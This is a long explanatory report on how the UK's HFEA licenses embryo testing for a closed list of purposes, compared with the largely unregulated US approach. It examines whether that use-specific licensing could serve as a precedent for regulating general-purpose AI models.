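# Regulation of embryo selection in the UK and the US as a precedent for licensing AI by permitted use

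## What is embryo selection, and why compare its regulation with AI's?

Embryo selection is the choice of one embryo over others for transfer to the womb, usually after a genetic test. It depends on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body, often producing several embryos. UK law lists five purposes for which a clinic may test embryos, and a permanent agency, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), licenses the clinics. The United States, by contrast, has no federal rule on what parents may select for, and leaves the matter largely to doctors, companies and the guidelines of professional societies. For most of a decade, some British politicians and writers have held up the UK's handling of IVF as a model for governing artificial intelligence.

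### One biopsy, several uses

An IVF cycle usually starts with a week or two of hormone injections, which ripen several eggs at once. A doctor collects the eggs, an embryologist fertilises them, and the embryos grow in an incubator for five or six days, until each has a hundred or more cells. The embryologist then biopsies each embryo, taking a few cells from the outer layer, which would become the placenta, and none from the inner cluster, which would become the fetus. The clinic typically freezes the embryos while a laboratory copies and reads the DNA. Once the results are back, the patients and their doctor choose an embryo, and the clinic thaws it and transfers it to the uterus.

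This is preimplantation genetic testing, or PGT (older texts call it PGD). What the laboratory looks for depends on why the patients came:

- PGT-M looks for a single-gene condition that runs in the family, such as cystic fibrosis or Huntington's disease. A close relative, PGT-SR, looks for rearranged chromosomes that a parent carries.
- PGT-A counts chromosomes. Clinics may suggest it after repeated miscarriages, since an embryo with too many or too few chromosomes often fails to develop.
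- PGT-P adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, a prediction of disease risk or of a trait. How much such a score can tell anyone about a single embryo is in dispute.
- Tissue matching looks for an embryo whose tissue type matches that of a sick brother or sister, so that the new child could donate cells, often from the umbilical cord.
- Sex selection reads the X and Y chromosomes. Some parents want it because a disease in the family mostly strikes boys, others because they have three sons and would like a daughter.

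The embryologist does much the same work in every case, but the law treats the cases differently. *Polygenic scores and PGT*, from the NHS Genomics Education Programme, explains that a UK clinic may use PGT-M where there is a significant risk of a serious condition, but that the HFEA has said PGT-P is illegal and a clinic offering it would risk its licence and criminal charges. Some private clinics in the United States sell PGT-P. Sex selection divides countries even more clearly, because the test and the result can be identical and only the parents' reason differs. *Regulation of PGD* (English and Braude, 2014) found that European countries generally outlaw sex selection for non-medical purposes, while the United States allows it for "family balancing".

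A general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products, poses a similar problem. The same model can draft a school worksheet, summarise a patient's notes, rank job applicants or search software for security holes, and few people would want one rule for all of these. Lord Leong, answering for the UK government in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, called AI "a general-purpose technology, with uses across every sector of the economy", and said that most of it should therefore be regulated at the point of use (transcript republished by Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, makes a similar argument about hospitals. It says that asking whether a model is safe is necessary, but that a hospital also has to ask whether staff are using it safely "here, by these people, for this purpose".

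The two parties that matter in any such rule are the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which puts it to a particular use. The deployer may be a hospital, a bank or the developer itself when it runs a chatbot. Some developers also release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that anyone with the right hardware can run and alter it. In *Regulating AI*, an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Bronwyn Howell pointed out that developers who work in the open may know what they tested for and still have no control over who uses the model later. An IVF clinic is rarely in that position, because it stores the embryos itself.

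### Permission first, or disclosure

A regulator concerned with how a technology is used can require companies to get a licence or to disclose what they are doing. A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful until the regulator approves it. Under a duty to disclose, the activity is lawful from the start and the company only has to report it. If the regulator objects to what the company reports, it has to find a legal power to intervene.

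Suppose a company wants to sell a model that advises judges on bail. Under a licensing law, it cannot start until the regulator approves its application. Under a disclosure law, it can start once it has filed a report, and it can continue unless the regulator objects. A licensing law with a closed list of purposes also forbids any use the legislature did not foresee, while a disclosure law allows it. This difference matters a good deal for AI models because users keep finding new uses for them.

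The UK applies the stricter of these defaults to embryo testing. A clinic needs a licence, which can authorise testing only for purposes listed in the statute. Testing for any other purpose is prohibited unless Parliament changes the law. A use-specific licence is one that, like this, gives legal permission to use a technology for a named purpose.

### The Warnock committee and the 14-day rule

The UK system grew out of a dispute over embryo research. The public generally welcomed the birth of Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, in 1978. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, which draws on the historian Duncan Wilson, attitudes later soured, and treatment was leaving spare embryos that people had to decide what to do with. Some people opposed all research on them, while others wanted scientists to be free to study embryos for as long as they could keep them alive.

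In 1982 the UK government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of inquiry, which reported in 1984. Many people expected the committee to say when a human life begins, but it declined because it held that answers to such questions were "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements". According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, it instead asked a more practical question: up to what stage of development is it justifiable to destroy an embryo?

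The committee recommended a limit of 14 days after fertilisation. Around then the primitive streak appears, a structure that marks where the brain and spinal cord will form, and after that point the embryo can no longer split into twins. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* describes how the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond that limit and set up the HFEA, which began work in August 1991. In an interview quoted by BioEdge, Warnock later said the fixed number was "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament".

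An ethics board advising the US government proposed the 14-day limit in 1979, three years before Warnock's committee met, though people who admire this history tend to call it a British invention. Another American panel backed the same limit in 1994, but it never became federal law. Of the two countries, only the UK put it in a statute enforced by a regulator.

The 14-day limit covers embryos "for whatever purpose", in the words of *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, so a scientist studying miscarriage and a scientist studying gene editing must stop on the same day. Under the rules on embryo testing, purpose decides nearly everything. The 1990 Act, as amended, therefore contains two kinds of rule that would translate into different AI laws. An AI law modelled on the 14-day rule would ban building systems beyond some level of capability, regardless of who wanted them or why, while one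 modelled on the testing rules would license a model for a particular use, such as reading mammograms.

The 14-day rule has lasted more than 35 years, partly because for decades nobody could grow embryos long enough to break it. When the American board first suggested the number, scientists had trouble keeping embryos alive at all, and 14 days looked like more than enough, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*. In 2016, two teams reported growing embryos for 12 or 13 days. Scientists can now go past 14, PoliticsHome notes, and some want a longer limit. The HFEA recommended in 2023 that the government modernise parts of the Act, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants amendments to deal with embryo models, which researchers grow from stem cells and which the drafters had no reason to mention in 1990. In a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament,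 2026), a peer who praised Warnock's achievement also compared the law to the UK's railways, warning that the country that goes first risks falling behind. The rule's long survival is weaker evidence than it looks, though not a sign of failure, because the rule has only recently begun to restrict researchers.

### How IVF became an argument about AI

The comparison predates ChatGPT. It came up in the inquiry for *AI in the UK*, an April 2018 report by the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer, said in written evidence that Warnock's committee had "settled public opinion" and let both citizens and businesses benefit from the technology. Matt Hancock, then a minister, cited the HFEA as an example for a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but he also said that the centre "will not be a regulatory body", although the HFEA is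 one. The committee wrote that the centre was starting to resemble a regulator, given the HFEA example and the plan to put the centre on a statutory footing, and that the government should take care not to create one inadvertently.

By November 2018 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation existed as an advisory committee without powers. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer who had helped to propose it, told the Lords that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) had been the model all along, and asked how much of that thinking was left (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2018). This first attempt to copy the HFEA for AI kept the experts and the focus on ethics but dropped the power to refuse licences.

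Verity Harding, a former head of public policy at the AI company DeepMind, makes the fullest case for the comparison in *AI Needs You* (2024). She looks to the space race, IVF and the internet for lessons about AI, and rejects the more usual comparison with the atomic bomb. She argues that Warnock won agreement on clear rules for IVF during the culture wars of the 1980s, took the subject out of party politics, and gave investors enough certainty to build an industry. The economist Jason Furman, reviewing the book, wrote that Harding is committed to a process and not to any specific policy. That seems a fair reading, so the book gives only limited support for licensing AI by permitted use.

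Baroness Harding returned to the theme on 8 January 2026, in the debate Lord Leong was answering. In her speech, also in Parallel Parliament, she praised Warnock for deciding what ought to happen while embryos still survived in the laboratory for only a couple of days. She argued that the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, examines what models do but never what they should do, and she wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to work on that question. Lord Leong did not take up the idea. She raised it again on 26 January, and the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied by pointing to the institute's research, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). Later that week, in a debate on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath repeated the argument and Lord Tarassenko backed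 an ethics commission. Both speeches are in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. Lord Holmes had earlier credited Warnock's public engagement with making IVF an ordinary part of life, in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*.

These speakers admire Warnock's commission for thinking ahead, listening to the public and setting a clear limit, but none of them proposed in these speeches that AI should need a licence for each use. Warnock's success is some evidence that a good commission can settle an argument, but it is little evidence of whether an agency could list the permitted uses of a model that does thousands of things and keep that list up to date.

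There seems to be little sustained criticism of the IVF comparison. The Morning Star, a left-wing newspaper, found Verity Harding's case studies instructive but objected that the "we" who govern technology in her book are official society, and that she doesn't mention the labour movement. One Goodreads reader doubted that the three histories were a good proxy for AI but didn't say why.

The most useful objection to governing AI by its uses comes from Lord Clement-Jones, who likes the analogy with embryo regulation. Speaking in Lord Hunt's debate, he regretted that the government had never followed Warnock's approach. But he also argued that people cannot "regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator" sector by sector, because by then they will have lost control of the system itself. He was criticising ministers' policy of regulating AI at the point of use, which mostly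 relies on existing law and does not generally require deployers to get permission first. The same objection would apply to a use-specific licence, which also governs what people do with a model and not how it is developed. The objection is much weaker for a model that screens job applicants. Lord Tarassenko made a similar distinction when he welcomed sector regulators for narrow AI and asked for a consultation on rules for general AI.

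The people who invoke Warnock and the people who want to regulate AI by use are mostly on different sides of the British debate, and the case for combining the two ideas still has to be made. That case depends on whether the UK's system for regulating embryo testing, with its closed list of purposes and an agency that can refuse permission, would work for AI models, which deployers can use for almost anything. The US record is relevant to a separate question, whether voluntary commitments hold when breaking them is profitable. Many AI companies operate under voluntary safety policies that they write themselves and promise to follow. US fertility medicine has relied for decades on professional guidelines that are not legally binding, so the way clinics and testing companies have behaved under them is indirect evidence of how well such promises hold.

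## What may embryos be tested for in the UK, and who decides?

In the UK, Parliament decides the purposes for which a clinic may test embryos, and the HFEA decides which diseases qualify. Paragraph 1ZA of Schedule 2 to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, the law that followed the Warnock report, lists the five permitted purposes. A clinic that wants to test for an inherited disease also needs the HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee to agree that the disease is serious enough. By May 2026 the committee and its predecessors had approved more than 2,000 conditions.

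### The five purposes

Paragraph 1ZA lists these purposes:

- (a) To see whether the embryo has an abnormality that may affect its chances of leading to a live birth. The official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* give the example of an abnormal number of chromosomes that is likely to end in miscarriage, which is what PGT-A looks for.
- (b) To see whether the embryo has an abnormality of its genes, chromosomes or mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and that carry a little DNA of their own), where there is a particular risk of one. PGT-M for cystic fibrosis comes under this heading.
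- (c) To learn the embryo's sex, where there is a particular risk that the child will have a serious condition that affects only one sex, or one sex significantly more than the other. Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which mostly affects boys, is a typical case.
- (d) To find a tissue match for a sick brother or sister, if the child's cord blood, bone marrow or other tissue could treat the illness. Whole organs don't count.
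- (e) To check whose embryo it is, if there is doubt about whose eggs or sperm went into it, as there might be after a mix-up in the laboratory.

Clinics usually refer to embryo tests by type, such as PGT-A or PGT-M, and HFEA staff think this has added to confusion about what the law allows. They plan to replace these names with the purposes of testing in the agency's documents where possible, according to the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026), a set of papers for its board meeting on 20 May.

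Purpose (b) depends on two kinds of risk. The embryo has to be at "particular risk" of the abnormality, which in practice depends on inheritance. If both parents carry a faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, for example, each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting two faulty copies. A person with the abnormality also has to be at "significant risk" of a serious disability, illness or other medical condition. Significant risk can fall well short of certainty. In March 2026 the committee approved testing for one form of inherited susceptibility to breast and ovarian cancer, although many women who carry such variants never develop either. Paragraph 1ZA does not define "serious" or "significant", so the committee has to interpret them case by case.

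Paragraph 1ZB bans sex selection for social reasons. The ban covers any practice designed to produce a child of a particular sex, so a clinic could not avoid it by sorting sperm instead of testing embryos. There are medical exceptions, so a couple at risk of having a son with Duchenne muscular dystrophy can still choose a girl.

### The Hashmi case and the closed list

The HFEA worked without this list for its first 18 years. The original 1990 Act let it license practices for determining whether an embryo was "suitable" for placing in a woman, but did not define "suitable". The dispute over what the word covered went to court in a case involving a boy from Leeds.

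Zain Hashmi had beta thalassaemia major, a blood disorder that requires regular transfusions for life. Stem cells from a donor with matching tissue could cure him, but nobody in his family matched. His mother, Shahana, conceived twice, hoping for a child who would match. She ended one pregnancy after a test showed that the fetus had the same disease, and the child born from the other was not a match. With IVF, she could choose an embryo before becoming pregnant. When both parents carry the thalassaemia gene, three in four embryos do not have the disease and one in four matches a given sibling, so about three in sixteen are both free of the disease and a match.

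The HFEA agreed in principle in December 2001 and licensed the Hashmis' clinic two months later. Josephine Quintavalle, who ran the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics, took the agency to court. She argued that "suitable" could refer only to an embryo's own capacity to become a healthy child, and that a poor match for a brother did not make an embryo unsuitable. The High Court agreed with her in 2002, but the Court of Appeal overturned its ruling in 2003. In April 2005 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously ruled for the HFEA in *R (Quintavalle) v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority*.

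Lord Hoffmann, in one of the two main speeches, held that suitability depends on context, so the HFEA could consider what the particular woman wanted from her treatment. In his view, Parliament had set up the agency to make this sort of ethical decision about techniques that were still developing. On this reading, the HFEA could in theory also license a test for eye colour if a woman cared about it. Lord Brown, in the other speech, answered that Parliament would surely step in if the agency proposed to allow selection for purely social reasons.

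The HFEA had changed its own policy on tissue matching in the meantime. In August 2002 it refused a request for tissue matching from the Whitaker family, whose son Charlie had a rare anaemia. His illness had probably arisen by chance, so his parents' embryos were at no special risk of it and would not themselves benefit from a biopsy. The Whitakers went to a clinic in Chicago and had a matching son in 2003. In 2004 the HFEA stopped distinguishing between such cases and those where the embryo was itself at risk.

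Parliament replaced this discretion with the closed list in the 2008 Act, which inserted paragraphs 1ZA and 1ZB into the 1990 Act from 1 October 2009. Purpose (d) allows tissue matching when the sibling has a serious illness, even if the embryo is not itself at risk, so it would have covered the Whitakers. Parliament also wrote into statute the ban on social sex selection, which had previously been HFEA policy.

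Britain has therefore tried two versions of a licence tied to use, and people who cite the HFEA as a model for AI rarely say which one they mean. Under the older version, the agency could approve a new purpose on its own authority, as it did for the Hashmis, but it could also refuse one family and then change its position two years later. Under the newer version, the five permitted purposes are published in advance, and the agency cannot add to them.

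### Who has to approve what

Before it tests anything, a clinic needs a treatment licence that expressly includes embryo testing. What it needs after that depends on the purpose.

For (a) and (e), a clinic needs only its licence, and the HFEA doesn't approve each condition. The clinic decides whether an abnormality may affect the chance of a live birth, or whether there is real doubt about whose embryo it is. The HFEA's board tightened this slightly in May 2026 by agreeing that clinics should write down their reasons before asking for a test under either purpose. Under (a), this applies only to tests for something other than a whole missing or extra chromosome, and the clinic must also record its evidence. Clinics don't have to send these records to the HFEA, but inspectors can ask to see them.

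For (b) and (c), the Statutory Approvals Committee must approve the condition. An ordinary approval adds the condition to the HFEA's approved list, and any clinic with a testing licence can then test for it without seeking further approval.

The committee scrutinises purpose (d) most closely, because it considers each family separately. It asks whether the sick child is the child of at least one of the people whose eggs or sperm made the embryo, whether the illness is serious, and whether the new baby's tissue could treat it. The illness must also already be on the approved list.

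Each clinic's licence also includes standard conditions, whose numbers begin with T. Four of them restrict what the clinic may do with embryos it has tested.

T86 prohibits a clinic from preferring an embryo with a known serious abnormality to one without. Deaf campaigners objected to the same rule when Parliament debated it in 2008, because it could stop a deaf couple from choosing an embryo likely to be deaf. The rule applies only to a choice between embryos, so it does not stop a couple from using an affected embryo if all of theirs are affected. T87 applies an equivalent rule to embryos whose sex puts them at particular risk of a serious condition.

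Under T88, a clinic may not transfer an embryo if anyone has run a test that provides genetic information about it and the HFEA had not expressly authorised that test. T88 also prohibits using the results of any test to choose an embryo's sex for social reasons. A laboratory looking for a disease gene can often see the sex chromosomes too. Under T89, a clinic may test only for genetic conditions that the HFEA has expressly authorised.

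### One application, from clinic to decision

On 27 May 2025 the committee considered an application from the clinic Fertility Exeter to test embryos for 17-beta hydroxysteroid dehydrogenase III deficiency, a rare condition in which the testes make too little testosterone. An affected baby with XY chromosomes, the usual male pair, may look like a girl at birth, and the family may find out only at puberty, when the voice deepens and periods fail to start.

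The committee's papers included the clinic's application form, a report by an independent peer reviewer whose name was removed, and minutes from 2010, when an earlier HFEA committee had approved testing for a similar condition. Genetic Alliance UK, a charity for people with genetic conditions, supplied a statement on what the condition means for patients and their families. The statement arrived after staff had sent out the other papers. Five members made the decision, with a specialist medical adviser and a lawyer on hand, according to the minutes in the HFEA's *Statutory Approvals Committee* (2025).

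Members follow a decision tree, a flow chart that the agency includes in the HFEA's *PGT-M* (2025). Its main questions are:

1. Is the test for one of the purposes in the Act?
2. Have staff confirmed that the condition is not already on the list?
3. Is there a particular risk that the embryo will have the abnormality, and why?
4. Is there a significant risk that a person with the abnormality will have a serious disability, illness or medical condition, and why is it serious?
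5. If the clinic also wants to test for sex, does the condition affect only one sex, or one significantly more than the other?

If the answer to an essential question is no, the committee either refuses and gives reasons, or adjourns and asks for more information. If it authorises the test, it must explain its reasoning on risk and seriousness and specify what staff should add to the list.

In the Exeter case, the particular risk was a one in eight chance of an affected child. If both parents carry the faulty gene, an embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies, and half of all embryos are XY. The peer reviewer thought that nearly every XY child with two copies would have the condition. The evidence for XX children was sparse, though the reviewer suspected that the effects were much less common. The committee decided that the condition was serious, citing repeated surgery, lifelong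 hormone treatment, infertility and a raised risk of testicular cancer. It approved the test under (b), and also under (c), so that the clinic could look for embryos that were both XY and affected.

Outright refusals happen but seem to be uncommon. In the HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2024), the committee's deputy chair reported one in which there was too little data to support the application. In February and March 2026, the committee decided eight PGT-M applications and approved all of them, one with a restriction.

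The restricted approval doesn't match any of the three outcomes in the decision tree. On 24 February 2026 a London clinic asked to test for a rare condition involving short stature and unusual facial and skeletal features. The summary in the HFEA's May board papers is "Approved for applicant patients only", with no reasons. The decision appears to let one family go ahead without opening the test to everyone else. The Act allows this because the HFEA can attach conditions to a testing licence. The committee can therefore, at least occasionally, decide on testing for an inherited disease one family at a time, as it does for tissue matching.

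### How serious is serious enough?

The committee's guidance lists factors to consider, including how quickly a disease progresses, how far it impairs the body or mind, whether it shortens life, whether doctors can treat it, and how invasive the treatment is. None of these factors has a threshold or a weight. The most consequential part of the committee's approach, which appears repeatedly in the minutes, is to judge a condition by its worst symptoms.

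In 2014, for instance, the committee authorised testing for achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism. According to the minutes in the HFEA's *Statutory Approvals Committee* (2014), the committee was satisfied that the risk was significant "given the condition's worst symptoms". Most people with achondroplasia have a normal life expectancy and normal intelligence, and many don't think of themselves as ill. A minority have dangerous compression of the spinal cord, and the committee based its decision on the severe cases.

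This method makes "significant risk" easier to satisfy than the words suggest. A committee that starts from a badly affected person may overlook how likely it is that someone with the abnormality will be badly affected. A practical reason for the method is that nobody knows the odds for many rare diseases. Doctors may have described only a few dozen patients, and the same variant can affect two members of one family quite differently.

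The committee's decisions on Aarskog-Scott syndrome suggest that likelihood can still count. The syndrome causes skeletal malformations and sometimes mild learning problems, and its severity varies a good deal. The committee considered it in 2014 and again in 2017 without approving it. Guy's Hospital in London applied on the last day of 2019, this time with letters from two consultant geneticists, the patients and their health visitor. One piece of advice from the geneticists was that although some patients have mild symptoms, there is a significant risk of a more severe form. The committee approved the test in June 2020, citing this new evidence, as the minutes in the HFEA's *Statutory Approvals Committee* (2020) record. (The minutes also describe the inheritance as autosomal recessive, which looks like a mistake, since they place the gene on the X chromosome.)

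Between 2017 and 2020 the strength of the application changed, but the disease did not. The committee may have been right to wait until somebody had shown that severe cases were reasonably likely. Still, a family whose clinic has the time and contacts to collect expert letters seems to have an advantage, at least when a condition is near the borderline.

Some of the hardest cases involve differences in sex development. In October 2024 the committee approved three conditions linked to the gene NR5A1. A parent who carries the variant may be fertile and have few or no symptoms, while a child who inherits it may have ambiguous genitalia or, rarely, life-threatening adrenal failure. Sixteen members of the public sent comments, according to the minutes in the HFEA's *Statutory Approvals Committee* (2024). As in the Exeter case, the committee counted "complex and painful surgical procedures" among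 its reasons for calling the conditions serious. Many intersex campaigners would object to this, because they oppose operating on children to make their bodies look more typical and think doctors could prevent the harm by not operating. Adrenal failure is a stronger reason, and it would still apply if surgeons stopped these operations.

The committee decides once, for everyone, whether a test is lawful, and each family then decides whether to have it. Under the HFEA's code of practice, the clinical team and the people seeking treatment should discuss how serious the condition is in their own case. Leaving this choice to families makes the worst-case method easier to defend, because parents can decline a test that was wrongly approved but cannot have one that was wrongly refused. This will be less reassuring to critics who worry about how society regards disabled people, since they think the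 list of approved conditions itself implies that some lives should be avoided.

### From 438 conditions to more than 2,000

The approved list had 438 conditions in January 2016. It had more than 1,900 by September 2025, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025), and more than 2,000 by May 2026.

The list gained roughly 150 conditions a year over the decade, but clinics submitted only 45 applications in the year to March 2025. Much of the difference probably arises because the committee often approves related conditions together. In 2021, it received an application for one type of achromatopsia, an eye disorder that causes severe colour blindness and poor sight, and approved testing for six types (HFEA, *Statutory Approvals Committee*, 2021). This saves later families from applying separately for nearly the same disease, but it also allows conditions to join the list before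 any patient has asked for them.

The HFEA warns in *PGT-M conditions*, the public version of the list, that a condition may be missing because no UK clinic has ever applied to test for it. The list reflects what clinics have asked for as well as what the committee thinks is serious, so a devastating disease can be absent from it.

Applications nearly doubled to 84 in the year to March 2026, and they are getting harder to assess. The committee's chair said in the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 11 March 2026* (2026) that it is seeing increasingly rare conditions, including some that don't yet have a number in OMIM, the standard catalogue of genetic diseases. In those cases the committee consults research bodies. Its overall workload, which at the time also included all requests for special permission to import or export eggs, sperm and embryos, rose by 24% in 2025. The board considered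 a full review of how it approves PGT-M but decided it did not need one yet.

The agency aims to process applications within an average of 60 working days, or about 12 weeks. In the year to March 2026, it met that target in each of the first four months and missed it in the last eight. Staff gave the average for the whole year as 67 working days, but the monthly averages ranged from 43 to 67 and only March was that high, so 67 may be the March figure rather than the annual average. Either way, the average exceeded the target by at most seven working days. Still, a three-month delay can matter to a woman in her late thirties or early forties, whose chances with IVF are falling. The wait falls on the first family to need a particular test, since later ones can use the approval straight away.

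Keeping the list up to date also means reviewing the conditions already on it. A disease that was untreatable when the committee approved it may since have become manageable, and treatability helps determine whether a disease is serious. In July 2013 the HFEA committed to reviewing the whole list every five years. It finished a review in 2017, so the next was due in 2022, but the agency delayed it and told clinics only in September 2025 that the work had begun. In the meantime, European regulators approved vosoritide, a drug that increases growth in children with achondroplasia. Reviewers have to decide questions such as whether extra height makes the condition less serious in the legal sense, given that the committee judged it by its worst symptoms.

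The HFEA's board agreed on 20 May 2026 to remove one old entry, a blanket approval for "chromosomal rearrangements (various)" given before Parliament codified the law. The phrase refers to chromosomes with pieces missing, duplicated or in the wrong place. The entry caused few problems while laboratories could see only large changes. As tests improved, clinics began asking about tiny deletions that it technically covered, some with minimal or unknown effects on health. Staff concluded that testing for these might be unlawful even though the entry appeared to permit it. There may be a transition period for patients already in treatment.

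The effect on clinics may be small. Staff surveyed some of the clinics and companies that offer testing and found that most testing for rearrangements already took place under purpose (a), on the grounds that the abnormality could prevent a live birth. Purpose (a) doesn't require the committee's approval, so a clinic that can honestly claim either purpose has an easier route than one that can rely only on (b). The new duty to write down reasons under (a) gives inspectors a way to check whether the claim is honest.

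Several expert reviewers are working through the other 2,000 or so entries with HFEA staff. The committee's chair told the board in May that she expected to present the results in the autumn of 2026, according to minutes in the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) papers for 1 July. The agency has promised to tell clinics about any approvals it withdraws. A family whose condition comes off the list would lose access to a test that earlier families had used lawfully.

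## What powers and resources does the UK agency have?

The HFEA is a small agency with a few drastic powers. In the year to March 2026, it had 85 full-time-equivalent staff and £6.8 million of operating income, and it oversaw 136 active clinics and research establishments, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). It can close a clinic immediately but cannot fine one, and it has almost no power over fertility businesses that never handle an embryo. It asked for wider powers in 2023, but Parliament has not yet granted them.

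### Who runs the agency and who pays for it

The board has 14 members. Nine are lay, meaning they are not doctors, embryologists or researchers in the field. The 1990 Act requires some members to have that professional background but does not let them form a majority, and it bars them from serving as chair or deputy chair. The health secretary appoints the members, usually for three years. The work is part-time and pays most of them between £5,000 and £10,000 a year.

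About 85% of the agency's funding comes from fees and bank interest, and the rest from a government grant. Nearly all the fee income comes from a charge on each treatment cycle rather than from licence fees. In 2022–23 a clinic paid £85 for each IVF cycle and £500 to apply for a new treatment licence, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023), led by Roland Green. The HFEA's income therefore depends on the number of cycles. In 2025–26 clinics carried out fewer than it expected while its IT costs rose, so it went into deficit, put off some spending and delayed recruitment.

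An agency this size also struggles to keep specialists. Green's team found that the HFEA was losing between 5% and 10% of its inspectors each year, often to better-paid private jobs. The agency had had no permanent in-house lawyer since June 2022. It borrowed one from a law firm for six months at a time, which cost about £50,000 a year extra.

### Licences, inspections and the person responsible

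Every clinic must name a "person responsible", who is legally accountable for all the licensed work there and for supervising everyone who does it, and who cannot delegate this duty. Someone else, such as a company or a hospital trust, may hold the licence. The HFEA complained in *Modernising fertility law* (2023) that the Act gives the person responsible onerous duties but no formal power to make a clinic's owners change anything, and that one person may cover several clinics in a chain. Nobody checks whether the owners of a private clinic are financially sound. Green's team still wanted each clinic to have a named individual, because people take the role seriously.

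A treatment licence can last up to five years. The HFEA usually grants four years, because it must inspect the premises at least every two years. Inspectors review a clinic's documents remotely and then visit. They carried out 92 inspections in 2025–26, including three because clinics were changing their premises or activities. Panels of three staff members decide routine licensing matters, and a committee of seven board members decides the harder ones.

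The law requires clinics to report incidents, such as a lost embryo or a patient's bad reaction to hormone injections. The HFEA processed 1,064 reports of incidents and near misses in 2025–26, up from 929 the year before. It is unclear whether more incidents occurred or clinics reported a larger share of them.

The inspection figures are also hard to interpret. Inspectors found 131 breaches of the rules, about 5% of them critical, in 88 inspections in 2024–25, according to the HFEA's *The Fertility Sector 2024/25* (2025). The Progress Educational Trust's *UK fertility clinics' safety improves despite major incident* reports 226 breaches for the previous year, when the HFEA counted 104 inspections. Breaches per inspection therefore fell from about 2.2 to 1.5. Clinics may have improved, but inspectors may also have become more lenient or visited better clinics that year.

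### What happens when a clinic breaks the rules

The HFEA has three formal sanctions. It can revoke a licence, suspend it with immediate effect, or add conditions, such as a ban on treating patients with donated eggs. It can also issue binding instructions called directions. A general direction applies to all clinics, while a special direction deals with a particular case, most often a request to import or export eggs, sperm or embryos. The chair of the Licence Committee told the board in March 2026 that special directions were valuable because the committee had such a limited range of powers, according to minutes from the HFEA (2026).

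Under the 1990 Act, creating, keeping or using an embryo without a licence is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The maximum is ten years for certain acts that no licence can authorise, such as keeping an embryo beyond the 14-day limit. In England and Wales, the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution. Green's team found little enforcement of the provisions on activity outside licensed premises.

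The HFEA can suspend a clinic's licence with immediate effect. Its Licence Committee did this in March 2024 to the Homerton Fertility Centre, an NHS clinic in east London, after three incidents in the clinic's embryo-freezing process within a year. The chief executive of the hospital trust said the incidents had led to "a small number of embryos either not surviving or being undetectable", according to the Hackney Citizen's *Homerton Fertility Centre's licence suspended* (2024). The clinic could not take new patients, but the HFEA made arrangements for patients who had already started medication.

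In May the committee extended the suspension until August while investigations continued (HFEA, 2024). The trust commissioned an independent investigation, and the committee then let treatment resume from 8 August, provided the clinic had acted on all the investigation's findings. The HFEA said the clinic could carry out only a limited number of cycles at first and that inspectors would make an unannounced visit within six months. An inspection report sent to the committee in June 2025 found nothing that needed improvement, according to HFEA board minutes (2025).

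The agency acted firmly here, and the clinic seems to have recovered. Suspension was the right kind of sanction because a fine would not have made the freezing process any safer. Suspension is poorly suited to a clinic that keeps incomplete records or misleads patients about prices, since closing the clinic would hurt patients most.

### Is the HFEA too close to the clinics?

A regulator that depends on fees from the businesses it polices has a reason to be lenient with them. The HFEA has only a weak incentive to spare any single clinic, because if it suspends one, many of the patients will go to another, which will pay the same fee. The incentive is stronger when a decision, such as whether to campaign against unnecessary treatment, could reduce the total number of IVF cycles. Treasury rules limit the problem somewhat by allowing the HFEA to charge clinics only what it costs to regulate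 them.

The regulators and the people they regulate also know each other. Each clinic has its own allocated inspector, according to an HFEA newsletter. At the March 2026 meeting, two board members declared paid advisory or consultancy work in the fertility sector (HFEA, 2026). Clinics seem fairly happy with their inspections. In an HFEA survey, 80% of responses were positive, but only 24 of a possible 88 surveys were returned. Clinics might also be as pleased with a lenient regulator as with a fair one.

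Lord Winston, a pioneer of embryo testing, has the opposite complaint. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), he said that inspectors had once called his laboratory the best they had visited, and that a different team gave it a terrible review the following year, although nothing the first team had praised had changed. He blamed jealousy among inspectors who worked in private practice. This is one man's account of an old dispute, but it points to a difficulty with expert inspectors, who may compete with the clinics they inspect. Baroness Nargund, who defended the HFEA in the same debate, sits on its board and led fertility units for more than three decades.

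The HFEA has real safeguards against conflicts of interest. Members must publish their interests and leave the room when a matter affects them, and a clinic can appeal to a committee with no board members on it. The Department of Health and Social Care's reviewers thought these arrangements were enough for the HFEA to manage conflicts while still using professionals' expertise, and recommended that it remain independent of both ministers and the industry. However, they did not examine its governance closely, because they had judged at the outset that it was good. The Homerton case is more direct evidence that the HFEA will act against a clinic, though it is weak evidence of how the agency would treat a large private chain with money for lawyers.

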